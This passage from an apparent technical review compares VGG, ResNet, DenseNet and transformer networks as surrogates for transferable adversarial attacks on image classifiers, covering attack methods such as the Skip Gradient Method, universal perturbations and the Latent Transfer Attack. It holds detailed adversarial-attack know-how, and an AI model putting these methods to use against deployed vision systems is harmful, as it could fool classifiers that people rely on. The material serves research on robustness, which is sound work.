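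However, this experiment is probably weak evidence about plain VGG. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, repeated it five times with the same code and four architectures, and specify that their VGG-16 had batch normalization. Their average rates from VGG-16 were 11.6% against ResNet-50, 13.9% against DenseNet-121 and 1.3% against Inception-v3. These are so close to the original figures that Zhao and colleagues almost certainly used VGG-BN as well. VGG-BN also did badly in the untargeted comparison by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, while Su and colleagues found plain VGG to be the best surrogate for targeted attacks too.

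The attack's settings can also put VGG-BN at a disadvantage. Weng and colleagues divided the scores by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax. This keeps $p_t$ from reaching 1 too soon. For ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, $T = 5$ already worked well. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, success rose from 0.6% at $T = 1$ to 6.9% at $T = 5$ and 11.1% at $T = 20$. An attacker who tuned the temperature on a ResNet would therefore underestimate VGG-BN as a surrogate.

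Stronger attacks reduce the gap between VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues also used object-based diverse input (ODI), which renders the image onto a 3D object such as a book or a pillow before computing each gradient. Over nine targets, two of them trained to resist attacks, ODI's average success rate was 53.4% from ResNet-50, 42.6% from DenseNet-121 and 37.7% from VGG-16. VGG-16's success rate was about 70% of ResNet-50's, compared with less than a fifth in their repeat of the logit-loss experiment, although the two experiments had different targets.

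*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) also reports a large gain for VGG-16 as a surrogate. The method searches for perturbations that still work when the image is changed slightly more. Adding it to an existing attack raised VGG-16's targeted success rate from 5.4% to 17.4% against ResNet-50 and from 9.5% to 28.4% against DenseNet-121.

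### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern $v$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big(f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_\infty \leq \xi$$

Here $\xi$ is the perturbation budget and $1-\delta$ is the share of images that the pattern should fool. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If $v$ does not yet change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest additional change that does, adds it to $v$ and brings the result back within the budget.

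They used 10,000 training images and a budget of 10, and tested the patterns on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. The table compares VGG with ResNet-152 on three targets outside both families: GoogLeNet, CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet) and VGG-F, a small network that shares VGG-16's name and Oxford origin but little else.

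| Surrogate | Surrogate itself | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | Mean of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 47.7% |

Both VGGs lead by more than ten points, even though each VGG's pattern fools its own network less often than ResNet-152's pattern fools ResNet-152. The 2016 experiment almost certainly used plain VGGs, so it suggests that their advantage on ImageNet can persist at a budget below 16. But it tested only one kind of attack and one ResNet.

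The ranking of surrogates changes when the pattern is made differently. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) uses no images and looks for a pattern that strongly activates the surrogate's convolutional layers. With the same budget, patterns made on VGG-F fooled GoogLeNet on 38.6% of images, compared with 34.3% for VGG-16 and 30.7% for VGG-19. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' experiment, VGG-F was the weakest of these three surrogates against GoogLeNet, at 48.4%. The *Fast Feature Fool* experiment did not include a ResNet.

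Zhao and colleagues made targeted universal perturbations by running their logit attack on a uniform grey image. With a budget of 16, the perturbations made VGG-16 assign the chosen label to 65.9% of images, compared with 22.8% for ResNet-50 and 21.8% for DenseNet-121. These are white-box results, so they show that VGG-16 is easy to control with a single pattern but do not show that the pattern transfers.

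### Trained generators

An attacker can also train a second network, a generator, to produce the perturbations. The generator learns from many images how to change them in ways that disrupt the surrogate. After training, it can perturb a new image in one pass, without computing gradients.

*NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) trained generators to disrupt individual channels in one of VGG-16's middle layers. It first trained a separate generator briefly for each of the layer's 512 channels, then fully trained the 40 that transferred best to DenseNet-121. The test used 5,000 ImageNet images and 41 targets.

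The generator that ranked first after the brief training had an average fooling rate of 60.6%. Four earlier generator methods averaged between 34.7% and 44.6%. The average hides large differences between targets:

| Target | Type | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 91.0% |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 89.1% |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 70.9% |
| Visformer | convolution and attention | 71.1% |
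| Swin | transformer | 28.8% |
| DeiT | transformer | 20.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 18.0% |

The fooling rate of 18.0% on ViT-B/16 is probably the share of predicted labels that change under attack. It cannot be the share of all images that the model gets wrong, because ViT-B/16 already mislabels 18.9% of these images without an attack. ConvNeXt is more accurate than ViT-B/16 on the same images (84.1% compared with 81.1%), so accuracy alone doesn't explain the low rate on ViT-B/16. Nakka and Alahi did not report results for the same generators trained on a ResNet, so their results show where attacks from VGG fail, but not whether attacks from a ResNet would do better.

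### Transformer targets

Vision transformers process images differently from convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between any two squares. Swin mostly limits attention to local windows, PiT shrinks the grid of squares between stages, and Visformer combines attention with convolutions.

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 as surrogates against both kinds of target. They ran their own attack and seven existing ones on 1,000 images. BFA, P2FA, MFAA and ILPD are feature-level attacks, which manipulate the surrogate's intermediate activations. GI-FGSM and ANDA improve the gradient steps, and DiffAttack changes the image through a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

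The published averages include the surrogate itself as a target. The table below instead uses only targets outside the VGG and ResNet families. The convolutional columns give the mean for MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3, and the transformer columns give the mean for ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin-T.

| Attack | Convolutional: VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Transformer: VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
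|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | 93.0% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 61.7% | 72.8% | 82.5% |
| P2FA | 83.3% | 90.5% | 96.9% | 46.0% | 68.1% | 80.9% |
| MFAA | 85.6% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 43.6% | 45.5% | 59.9% |
| ILPD | 91.7% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
| ANDA | 86.3% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 50.2% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| GI-FGSM | 75.3% | 57.3% | 67.7% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 44.6% |
| DiffAttack | 73.7% | 49.3% | 54.8% | 54.5% | 41.9% | 53.6% |

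VGG-16 beats both ResNets against convolutional targets under every attack except P2FA. Against transformers, it trails ResNet-50 under four attacks and ResNet-152 under six. Both sets of results come from the same adversarial images, so VGG-16's rank depends on the kind of target.

The gap is largest on ViT-B/16. BFA fools it with 30.4% of adversarial images crafted on VGG-16, 49.5% of those crafted on ResNet-50 and 66.6% of those crafted on ResNet-152. ResNet-152 is a better surrogate than VGG-16 against ViT-B/16 under all seven attacks. The gap is smaller on Visformer, where the BFA rates are 82.8%, 86.1% and 91.4%, respectively. One possible reason is that Visformer's convolutions make it more similar to VGG, but the experiment did not test this.

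Perturbation size does not explain the BFA results, because the typical root-mean-square change, calculated from the paper's image-quality scores, is about 12 out of 255 for all three surrogates. Under MFAA, the change is about 13 for VGG-16 and 11 to 12 for the ResNets, and this difference may explain some of VGG's lead against convolutional targets.

VGG also trails ResNet-152 when the target cleans its input first. One such defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which can also remove the adversarial perturbation. Against DiffPure, BFA succeeded on 19.6% of images crafted on VGG-16, 26.9% of those crafted on ResNet-50 and 39.3% of those crafted on ResNet-152. ResNet-152 was a better surrogate than VGG-16 against DiffPure under all seven attacks.

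### What the newer benchmarks add

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers many more attacks but cannot be used to rank VGG as a surrogate. Its single-surrogate tests mostly use ResNet-50, with ViT for attacks designed for transformers. It includes VGG-16 only as a target or as one of four surrogates that the attacker uses together.

The benchmark provides a check on the ResNet-50 figures but not on the VGG-16 figures. For BFA, P2FA, ANDA, GI-FGSM and DiffAttack, its success rates are within five points of those of Shaar and colleagues on every undefended target in both studies.

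It also gives a rough idea of how transformers perform as surrogates. LL2S, the attack from ViT with the highest average success, fools PiT on 80.6% of images and Swin on 92.7%. ILPD from VGG-16 reaches 60.1% and 79.0% on the same architectures in the tests of Shaar and colleagues. ILPD from VGG-16 does better against convolutional targets, fooling MobileNetV2 on 97.2% of images and Inception-v3 on 86.2%, compared with 91.3% and 79.1% for LL2S from ViT. These figures suggest that an attacker should prefer a transformer surrogate against transformer targets, but LL2S exploits features that only transformers have, so the comparison mixes the effect of the surrogate with that of the attack.

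*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared 14 attacks and found that AlexNet was the best surrogate for eight of them. Attacks made on small or simple networks generally transferred well, while large networks such as DenseNet-201 were among the worst surrogates. VGG may therefore share its advantage with other simple networks.

### The Latent Transfer Attack

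The highest published figures for VGG come from Shaar and colleagues' Latent Transfer Attack (LTA). It uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image-generation system, rather than adjusting pixels directly. The encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent code $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an image.

LTA changes $z$ so that the decoded image fools the surrogate. In each of 150 steps, it decodes $z$, applies four random combinations of resizing and cropping, and averages the surrogate's loss over the results. It then updates $z$ to minimize

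$$-\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[J\big(\tau(\mathrm{Dec}(z)), y\big)\Big] + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(|x^{adv}_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\; 0\big)$$

The first term rewards a high loss on the correct label $y$ after a random transformation $\tau$. The second penalizes changes beyond the budget $\epsilon$, averaged over the $n$ pixel values of the decoded image $x^{adv}$. Every ten steps, the attack smooths the change in $z$, which removes some of the fine-grained noise.

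| Surrogate | LTA, average | Best existing attack, average | BFA, average | LTA on ViT-B/16 | BFA on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 79.3% (ILPD) | 78.9% | 93.7% | 30.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 90.6% (P2FA) | 89.0% | 81.7% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 83.4% (P2FA) | 82.7% | 71.3% | 49.5% |

VGG-16 ranks last of the three surrogates when each uses its best existing attack, but first with LTA, even against ViT-B/16. The averages behind these rankings include the surrogate itself as a target, but leaving it out lowers them by at most about one point. Shaar and colleagues' suggested explanation, discussed in a later section, is that VGG's features are simple and generic.

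However, the images made on VGG-16 are also much more distorted. LTA penalizes changes above 16 but does not forbid them. The paper measures distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is lower for larger changes. One can convert it to a root-mean-square change on the 0 to 255 scale:

$$\text{change} = 255 \times 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$$

The PSNR is 18.75 decibels for VGG-16, 22.26 for ResNet-50 and 21.99 for ResNet-152, which correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 29, 20 and 20. A strict budget of 16 would keep this change at or below 16, so the attacks exceed the usual limit with all three surrogates, and by the most with VGG-16. The autoencoder causes part of this distortion, since encoding and decoding an image without any attack changes it by about 13.

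The penalty hardly restrains the attack. When Shaar and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ from 4 to 32 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. When they removed the smoothing step from ResNet-50, the change rose to about 26, still less than for VGG-16, and average success rose to 98.2%, close to VGG-16's 98.4%. This suggests that distortion could account for most or all of VGG's lead under LTA, although the comparison is not perfectly matched because removing the smoothing also alters the kind of perturbation.

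In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that general damage to the image can inflate untargeted transfer rates even at a strict budget of 16. They recommend either a budget of 4 or a targeted attack, because general damage rarely produces one particular wrong label. The LTA experiments used neither a strict budget of 4 nor targeted attacks.

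An attack can fool transformers at a high rate without a VGG surrogate. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes OPS, an attack that combines image transformations with random perturbations. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a strict perturbation budget of 16, OPS fools ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin on an average of 94.8% of images. The benchmark has no OPS result with VGG as the surrogate.

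### VGG's rank by attack and target

Under newer attacks, VGG's advantage is clearest against convolutional targets and its disadvantage is clearest against ViT-B/16. Several other comparisons lack a suitable VGG or ResNet result.

| Attack or target | VGG's rank | What a fairer comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Newer pixel and feature-level attacks, convolutional targets | ahead of both ResNets under six of seven attacks | more targets and a second set of VGG results |
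| The same attacks, transformer targets | behind ResNet-152 under six of seven, and behind ResNet-50 under four | a transformer surrogate under the same attacks |
| Targeted attacks with the logit loss | VGG-BN far behind ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | plain VGG under the same attack |
| Universal perturbations made from images | plain VGG ahead of ResNet-152 | newer ResNets and transformer targets |
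| Trained generators | unknown | the same generators trained on a ResNet |
| Latent Transfer Attack | ahead of both ResNets, but with more distortion | equal distortion for every surrogate |

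## The view that missing skip connections explain it

Su and colleagues suggested that attacks made on VGG transfer well because its simple convolutional design is "the stem of all other networks". On this view, later families kept VGG's stacks of small convolutions and added components of their own, such as skip connections. A perturbation made on VGG would then disturb what all the families share, whereas one made on a DenseNet would also exploit what is specific to DenseNets and so work mainly on other DenseNets.

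Su and colleagues offered the lack of skip connections as a possible explanation but did not test it. AlexNet and the three MobileNets among their 18 networks are also single chains without skip connections, yet both VGGs transferred better than any of them. Accuracy does not explain the difference, because the largest MobileNet, at 70.9%, is about as accurate as VGG-19. Lacking skip connections is therefore not enough to make a network a strong surrogate, though having them could still make a network a weaker one.

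### Overfitting to the surrogate

A stronger version of the view concerns how extra attack steps can overfit a perturbation to its surrogate. In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compared how quickly this happens with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They ran I-FGSM on both networks with 10,000 ImageNet images, a budget of about 8 and a step size of about 2.5, and measured how accurately other networks labelled the resulting images.

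With both surrogates, transfer improved over the first few steps and was poor again by 100 steps. The decline was steeper for ResNet-50, and VGG-19 and ResNet-101 showed the same contrast. Gu and colleagues blame the residual branches (the convolutions that each skip connection bypasses), not the skip connections themselves. They argue that these branches learn something other networks don't, so a perturbation loses its effect on those networks as it fits the branches more closely.

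They found a larger contrast in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. Perturbations made on PSPNet, which uses ResNet-50 to extract features, began to overfit after about five steps, while those made on FCN8s, which uses VGG-16, showed none even after 10,000 steps.

However, FCN8s is an older and simpler design than PSPNet, so the two differ in more than their feature extractors. FCN8s was also not the best surrogate, despite overfitting more slowly. Segmentation is usually scored by the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, and the target, PSPNet with ResNet-101, scores 79.1% on clean images. Attacks from FCN8s lowered this to 40.3%, but attacks from DeepLabv3, another segmentation network with ResNet-50, lowered it to 22.0%. DeepLabv3 has the advantage of a feature extractor from the same family as the target's, but so does PSPNet with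 ResNet-50, and its attacks only lowered the score to 37.1%.

The classification result also conflicts with Wu, Zhu and colleagues' finding that extra steps hurt the VGG-BNs and helped the ResNets and DenseNets. VGG-BN has no skip connections either, so their absence alone does not protect a surrogate from overfitting.

### The gradient of a residual network

To see how skip connections could affect transfer, consider three residual blocks in a row. Block $i$ computes $z_i = z_{i-1} + f_i(z_{i-1})$, where $f_i$ is the residual branch. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $J$ at the input to the first block is

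$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_3}\left(1+\frac{\partial f_3}{\partial z_2}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_0}\right)$$

Writing $f_i'$ for the derivative of branch $i$ and treating everything as a single number, the product of the three brackets expands to

$$1 + (f_1'+f_2'+f_3') + (f_1'f_2'+f_1'f_3'+f_2'f_3') + f_1'f_2'f_3'$$

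Each of the eight terms corresponds to one path from the loss back to the input. The 1 corresponds to the path that takes every skip connection, and the final term to the path through every branch. If each branch has a derivative of 0.5, the product is $1.5^3 = 3.375$, of which the all-skip path contributes 1.

In a plain chain, where $z_i = f_i(z_{i-1})$, the only gradient path goes through every layer. With the same derivatives, the gradient is $0.5^3 = 0.125$. In the residual network, that path contributes less than 4% of the total gradient.

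FGSM and I-FGSM use only the sign of the gradient, so its size alone does not affect the perturbation. In a real network, each path contributes its own value to the gradient at every pixel, and these values often have opposite signs. Giving some paths more weight can therefore change the sign of the total, which determines whether the attack makes the pixel lighter or darker.

### The Skip Gradient Method

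Wu and colleagues used this decomposition to design an attack, the Skip Gradient Method (SGM). It multiplies the gradient by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 each time the gradient passes backward through a residual branch:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\left(1+\gamma\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

SGM changes only the backward calculation, so the surrogate's predictions stay the same. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the total in the example above becomes $1.25^3 = 1.953$. The all-skip path still contributes 1, so its share rises from 30% to 51%.

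| Branches on the path | Number of paths | Ordinary gradient | Share | SGM, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 29.6% | 1 | 51.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 44.4% | 0.75 | 38.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 22.2% | 0.188 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 3.7% | 0.016 | 0.8% |
| Total | 8 | 3.375 | | 1.953 | |

The idea came from a small experiment on ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues made perturbations with the ordinary gradient and with versions of it that left out some of the last three residual branches, then tested them on VGG-19 with batch normalization. Perturbations made with the ordinary gradient fooled VGG-19 on 52.5% of images. Leaving out the last two branches raised this to 62.1%.

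They then compared ordinary PGD with SGM on eight surrogates, with Inception-v3 as the target. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that all the surrogates classified correctly, ten steps, a budget of 16 and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
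| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

SGM helped every surrogate, and the DenseNets most. Wu and colleagues counted about 30 times as many skip connections for it to use in DenseNet-201 as in ResNet-152.

SGM also makes somewhat larger perturbations than ordinary PGD within the same budget, which could explain part of its gain. The root-mean-square change was 7.7 out of 255 with SGM and 6.3 with PGD. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because an attack with momentum changed the images much more (12.6) and still transferred less well than SGM. From ResNet-152 to VGG-19, for example, PGD succeeded on 45.0% of images, the momentum attack on 65.4% and SGM on 79.9%.

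### A difficulty for the explanation

If the gradient through skip connections transfers best, a network without any should be a worse surrogate. Wu and colleagues regard skip connections as a security weakness because they make transferable attacks easier to produce. Their results therefore seem to contradict the view that VGG is a strong surrogate because it lacks skip connections.

One possible reply is that ordinary backpropagation gives the residual branches too much weight. An ordinary attack on a ResNet would then mix a highly transferable gradient with a less transferable one from the branches. VGG's gradient could be between these two in transferability. Its convolutions carry all the information about the image, whereas a residual branch only has to correct what the skip connection already carries, so VGG's layers may learn features that are more widely shared among classifiers.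 This would fit both the SGM results and Gu and colleagues' account of overfitting.

If the reply is right, ordinary attacks should transfer less well from networks with more residual branches. The evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary attacks against VGG-19 became less successful as the surrogate went from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. Against Inception-v3, however, the PGD column above shows no such decline. ResNet-152 is the best surrogate of the five ResNets, and the DenseNets, which have far more skip connections, are better still. Wu and colleagues suspect that shallow surrogates suit shallow targets and deep surrogates suit deep ones, which would explain both patterns even if residual branches don't reduce transfer.

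*Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) includes VGG-19 in a similar comparison. Its attack averages gradients over a series of images that lead up to the original. The table shows the targets common to all three surrogates.

| Surrogate | ResNet | Inception | PNASNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 94.0% | 84.7% | 86.2% | 96.2% |
| SENet | 90.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
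| DenseNet | 99.3% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 97.5% |

VGG-19 is a better surrogate than SENet and a worse one than DenseNet on every target, although both of those networks have skip connections. If skip connections reduce transfer, other differences between the networks can outweigh the effect.

It would also be wrong to reply that the gradient through the branches is pure noise. In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, a longer study of SGM, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) report that success falls if all of the gradient goes through the skip connections, because too little information about the image remains. The best value of $\gamma$ was about 0.2 for ResNet-50, and Wu and colleagues found that about 0.5 was best for DenseNets. The right amount of branch gradient therefore depends on the surrogate.

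A more direct test would compare plain VGG under PGD with a ResNet under both PGD and SGM, using the same images and targets. If VGG beat the ResNet under PGD but not under SGM, the weighting of the branches would be a plausible cause. Both SGM studies used VGGs only as targets, so neither made this comparison.

### Similar gains without skip connections

The reply also implies that VGG's ordinary gradient does not have the problem that SGM corrects in ResNets, but three sets of experiments suggest that the problem is more general.

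Wang, Mo and colleagues extended SGM to networks whose paths differ in length, whether or not they have skip connections. A typical Inception-v3 block, for example, sends its input along four parallel paths and joins the results. Two of the paths contain one convolutional layer each, one contains two and one contains three. The extended method multiplies the gradient by $\gamma$ at every convolutional layer, so at $\gamma = 0.6$ the four paths keep 0.6, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216 of their gradient.

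With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, this raised PGD's success against VGG-16 from 29.7% to 45.4% and against ResNet-152 from 13.8% to 20.8%. When the surrogate was ViT-B, a vision transformer that does have skip connections, success against VGG-16 rose less, from 16.3% to 21.0%.

Wang, Mo and colleagues conclude that the gradient from shorter paths should outweigh that from longer ones. They also prove that some value of $\gamma$ below 1 points the attack more directly away from the training data, which earlier work had linked to better transfer. But the proof covers only a single residual block with two inputs and two classes, and it assumes certain conditions on the block's derivatives. It does not compare residual networks with plain chains.

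The extended method has no effect on a VGG. Every path through VGG-16 passes through the same 16 layers with weights, so multiplying by $\gamma$ at each layer scales the whole gradient by $\gamma^{16}$. This doesn't change the gradient's signs, so the perturbation stays the same. SGM therefore improves ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks as surrogates but not VGGs, so VGG's rank depends on whether the comparison includes SGM.

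The path-length principle suggests another way to defend the explanation, since VGG's only path has 16 or 19 layers, while the longest path through ResNet-152 has 152. But most paths in a ResNet skip many blocks. If every branch again had a derivative of 0.5, a third of the gradient at each block would go through the branch. The average path, weighted by its contribution to the gradient, would then cross about 16 convolutional layers in ResNet-50 (about 5 of its 16 blocks) and about 50 in ResNet-152 (about 17 of its 50 blocks).

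By this rough count, ResNet-50 should be about as good a surrogate as VGG and clearly better than ResNet-152. But Liu and colleagues found that ResNet-152 was a better surrogate than ResNet-50 under every attack they tried, and it also did better against Inception-v3 in Wu and colleagues' table. Path length alone therefore does not predict which network is the better surrogate.

A different change to the backward pass does make VGG-BN a better surrogate. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) left the forward pass of VGG-19 with batch normalization unchanged, but in the backward pass they ignored the ReLUs in the later layers, which normally block the gradient wherever their input was negative. On CIFAR-10, with I-FGSM and a perturbation budget of about 8, this raised the transfer rate from 64.3% to 91.6% against a wide ResNet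 and from 61.9% to 89.9% against a DenseNet. Ordinary backpropagation was evidently far from the best choice for this VGG too.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, went further and created skip connections where the network had none. They split each convolution's filter $k$ into a fixed filter $I$, which simply adds up the input channels, and the remainder $k - I$. Since

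$$k * x = I * x + (k - I) * x$$

where $*$ stands for convolution, the output is the same as before. The attacker can then reduce the gradient through $k - I$ and leave the gradient through $I$ alone, as SGM does with a real skip connection. An automated search chose how much to reduce it at each layer, using a second network to check how well the attack transferred.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a search that adjusted only the real skip connections reached an average success rate of 57.4% against ordinary targets. A search that adjusted only the artificial ones reached 76.2%, and one that adjusted both and also changed the ReLUs reached 90.4%. Random settings for this combined version reached only 33.3%, so the gain depends on tuning the paths as well as having them. Xu and colleagues did not test a VGG as the surrogate, but the same split would work on any of a VGG's convolutions.

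The late layers seem to matter most. Xu and colleagues' search usually reduced the gradient most in the final layers, Guo and colleagues changed VGG's later layers, and Wu and colleagues' first gain came from leaving out the last two branches of ResNet-18. Plausibly, late layers tend to produce gradients specific to the surrogate, with or without skip connections. SGM would then work on ResNets because skip connections offer a convenient way around those layers, and its success would do little to explain why plain VGG works well as a surrogate in an ordinary attack.

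### Folding the skip connections away

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *RepVGG*, designed a network that makes it possible to separate the wiring from what the network learns. During training, each RepVGG block adds three branches together:

$$y = x + g(x) + f(x)$$

Here $g$ is a 1-by-1 convolution, $f$ is a 3-by-3 convolution, and each of the three branches has its own batch normalization. Blocks that change the number of channels or shrink the image leave out the $x$ branch. The block's only ReLU comes after the addition.

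After training, one can fold the three branches into a single 3-by-3 convolution:

1. As in a trained VGG-BN, one can absorb each branch's batch normalization into its filter and a bias.
2. The $x$ branch is equivalent to a 1-by-1 convolution that passes each channel to itself, multiplied by its batch-normalization constant.
3. A 1-by-1 filter is equivalent to a 3-by-3 filter with zeros everywhere except the centre.
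4. All three branches are now 3-by-3 convolutions of the same input, so one can add up their filters and their biases.

The result is a VGG-style chain of 3-by-3 convolutions and ReLUs. Suppose the input is a single number and the branches multiply it by 1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their sum is 1.5 times the input, which is also the output of a single layer with a weight of 1.5. Three such layers have a gradient of $1.5^3 = 3.375$, the same as the three residual blocks in the earlier example. A plain chain with the right weights can therefore have exactly the same gradient as a network with skip connections.

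The folded and unfolded networks compute the same function, so they have the same input gradients, even though one has a skip connection in most of its blocks and the other has none. FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD would produce the same perturbations on both, apart from rounding errors, and so the same transfer rates. Under an ordinary attack, skip connections in the finished network therefore cannot by themselves make it a better or worse surrogate. Their effect must come from the weights the network learns when it trains with them.

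SGM does treat the two versions differently. On the unfolded network, it can shrink the gradient through $g$ and $f$ while leaving the $x$ branch alone, but the folded network has no separate branch whose gradient it can shrink. The direction SGM uses therefore depends on how a programmer writes the network, as well as on the function it computes. Xu and colleagues exploit this by reversing the folding to create artificial skip connections, an idea they credit to RepVGG. SGM's success on ResNets is thus evidence about a modified attack and cannot show whether skip connections help or harm transfer under an ordinary one.

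The closest experimental check concerns a different attack, model inversion, which tries to reconstruct the images a classifier learned from. *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested RepVGG face classifiers before and after folding. Across four network sizes, the attack's accuracy ranged from 84.3% to 90.2% before folding and from 84.8% to 90.1% after, and no network changed by more than half a percentage point. Similar results are expected because folding does not change the function a network computes.

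The argument applies exactly only to networks like RepVGG. An ordinary ResNet does not reduce to a chain of single convolutions in this way, because each of its branches has a ReLU between its convolutions. A ResNet may therefore be able to compute functions that a VGG of similar size cannot. Even so, its ordinary input gradient depends only on the function it computes.

Skip connections can greatly affect what a network learns. Ding and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy of just over 72% for VGG-16 with modern components such as batch normalization and over 80% for the best RepVGG, although the RepVGGs also differ in size and training. They suggest that RepVGG's extra branches make training easier because $n$ three-branch blocks act like a collection of $3^n$ smaller networks. The branches may not be necessary even during training, since *Reparameterization through Spatial Gradient Scaling*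 (2023) reports that rescaling a plain network's weight gradients can imitate their effect.

Missing skip connections can therefore explain VGG's advantage only if training without them produces weights whose gradients transfer better. RepVGG offers a way to test this. One could train the same chain of convolutions with and without RepVGG's extra branches, then merge the branches into the convolutions before the attack. Both surrogates would then have the same layers and no skip connections, so any difference in transfer would come from the weights.

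The two networks would probably also differ in accuracy, a problem that the matched 18-layer networks of He and colleagues largely avoid. A ResNet-50 without batch normalization, covered in the section on that explanation, allows the reverse comparison because it keeps its skip connections. If skip connections do change the learned weights in a way that matters for transfer, the effect might show up in local gradient similarity, which measures how much the gradient changes close to an image.

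## The view that VGG has smoother, more linear gradients

An attacker computes the surrogate's gradient at one image and then moves some distance away from that image. If the gradient changes quickly along the way, the attacker follows a direction that was right only at the starting point. This suggests an explanation for VGG's advantage in three steps:

1. A perturbation transfers when it follows a direction that raises the loss of many networks, not only the surrogate's.
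2. Rapid changes in the surrogate's gradient around an image hide those shared directions.
3. VGG's gradient changes less around an image than the gradients of ResNets and DenseNets do.

Attacks made on VGG fool a ResNet more often than attacks made on a ResNet fool VGG. Similarity between the two networks cannot explain this difference because it is the same in both directions, but smoothness could because it is a property of one network. There is good evidence that smoother gradients help attacks transfer, but much less evidence that VGG's gradients are smoother.

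### Directions that networks share

The idea of shared directions goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced FGSM. Their linearity hypothesis, as Guo and colleagues summarize it, is that adversarial examples exist and transfer because trained networks resemble linear models of the same data. Moving an input in a given direction changes a linear model's score at the same rate from any starting point. Two linear models trained on the same images should have similar weights, so a direction that misleads one should mislead the other.

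For real networks, one can compare the surrogate's gradient $g_A$ with the target's gradient $g_B$ at the same image. If the attacker moves a short distance $d$ along $g_A$, the target's loss changes by about

$$\Delta J_B \approx d\,\lVert g_B\rVert \cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares surrogates by gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the target's loss gradients. An attack works as well as one using the target's own gradient when the cosine is 1, but barely changes the target's loss when it is 0.

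### Noise that hides the shared direction

Wu, Zhu and colleagues explain how rapid changes in the gradient could lower this cosine. They draw on work by Balduzzi and colleagues (2017) on shattered gradients for the idea that a network's gradient can be very noisy even when the network has learned its training images well. Two accurate networks should have roughly similar boundaries between classes. But if the surrogate's loss has many small ripples, its gradient at an image depends partly on the nearest ripple, and the target's ripples are in different places.

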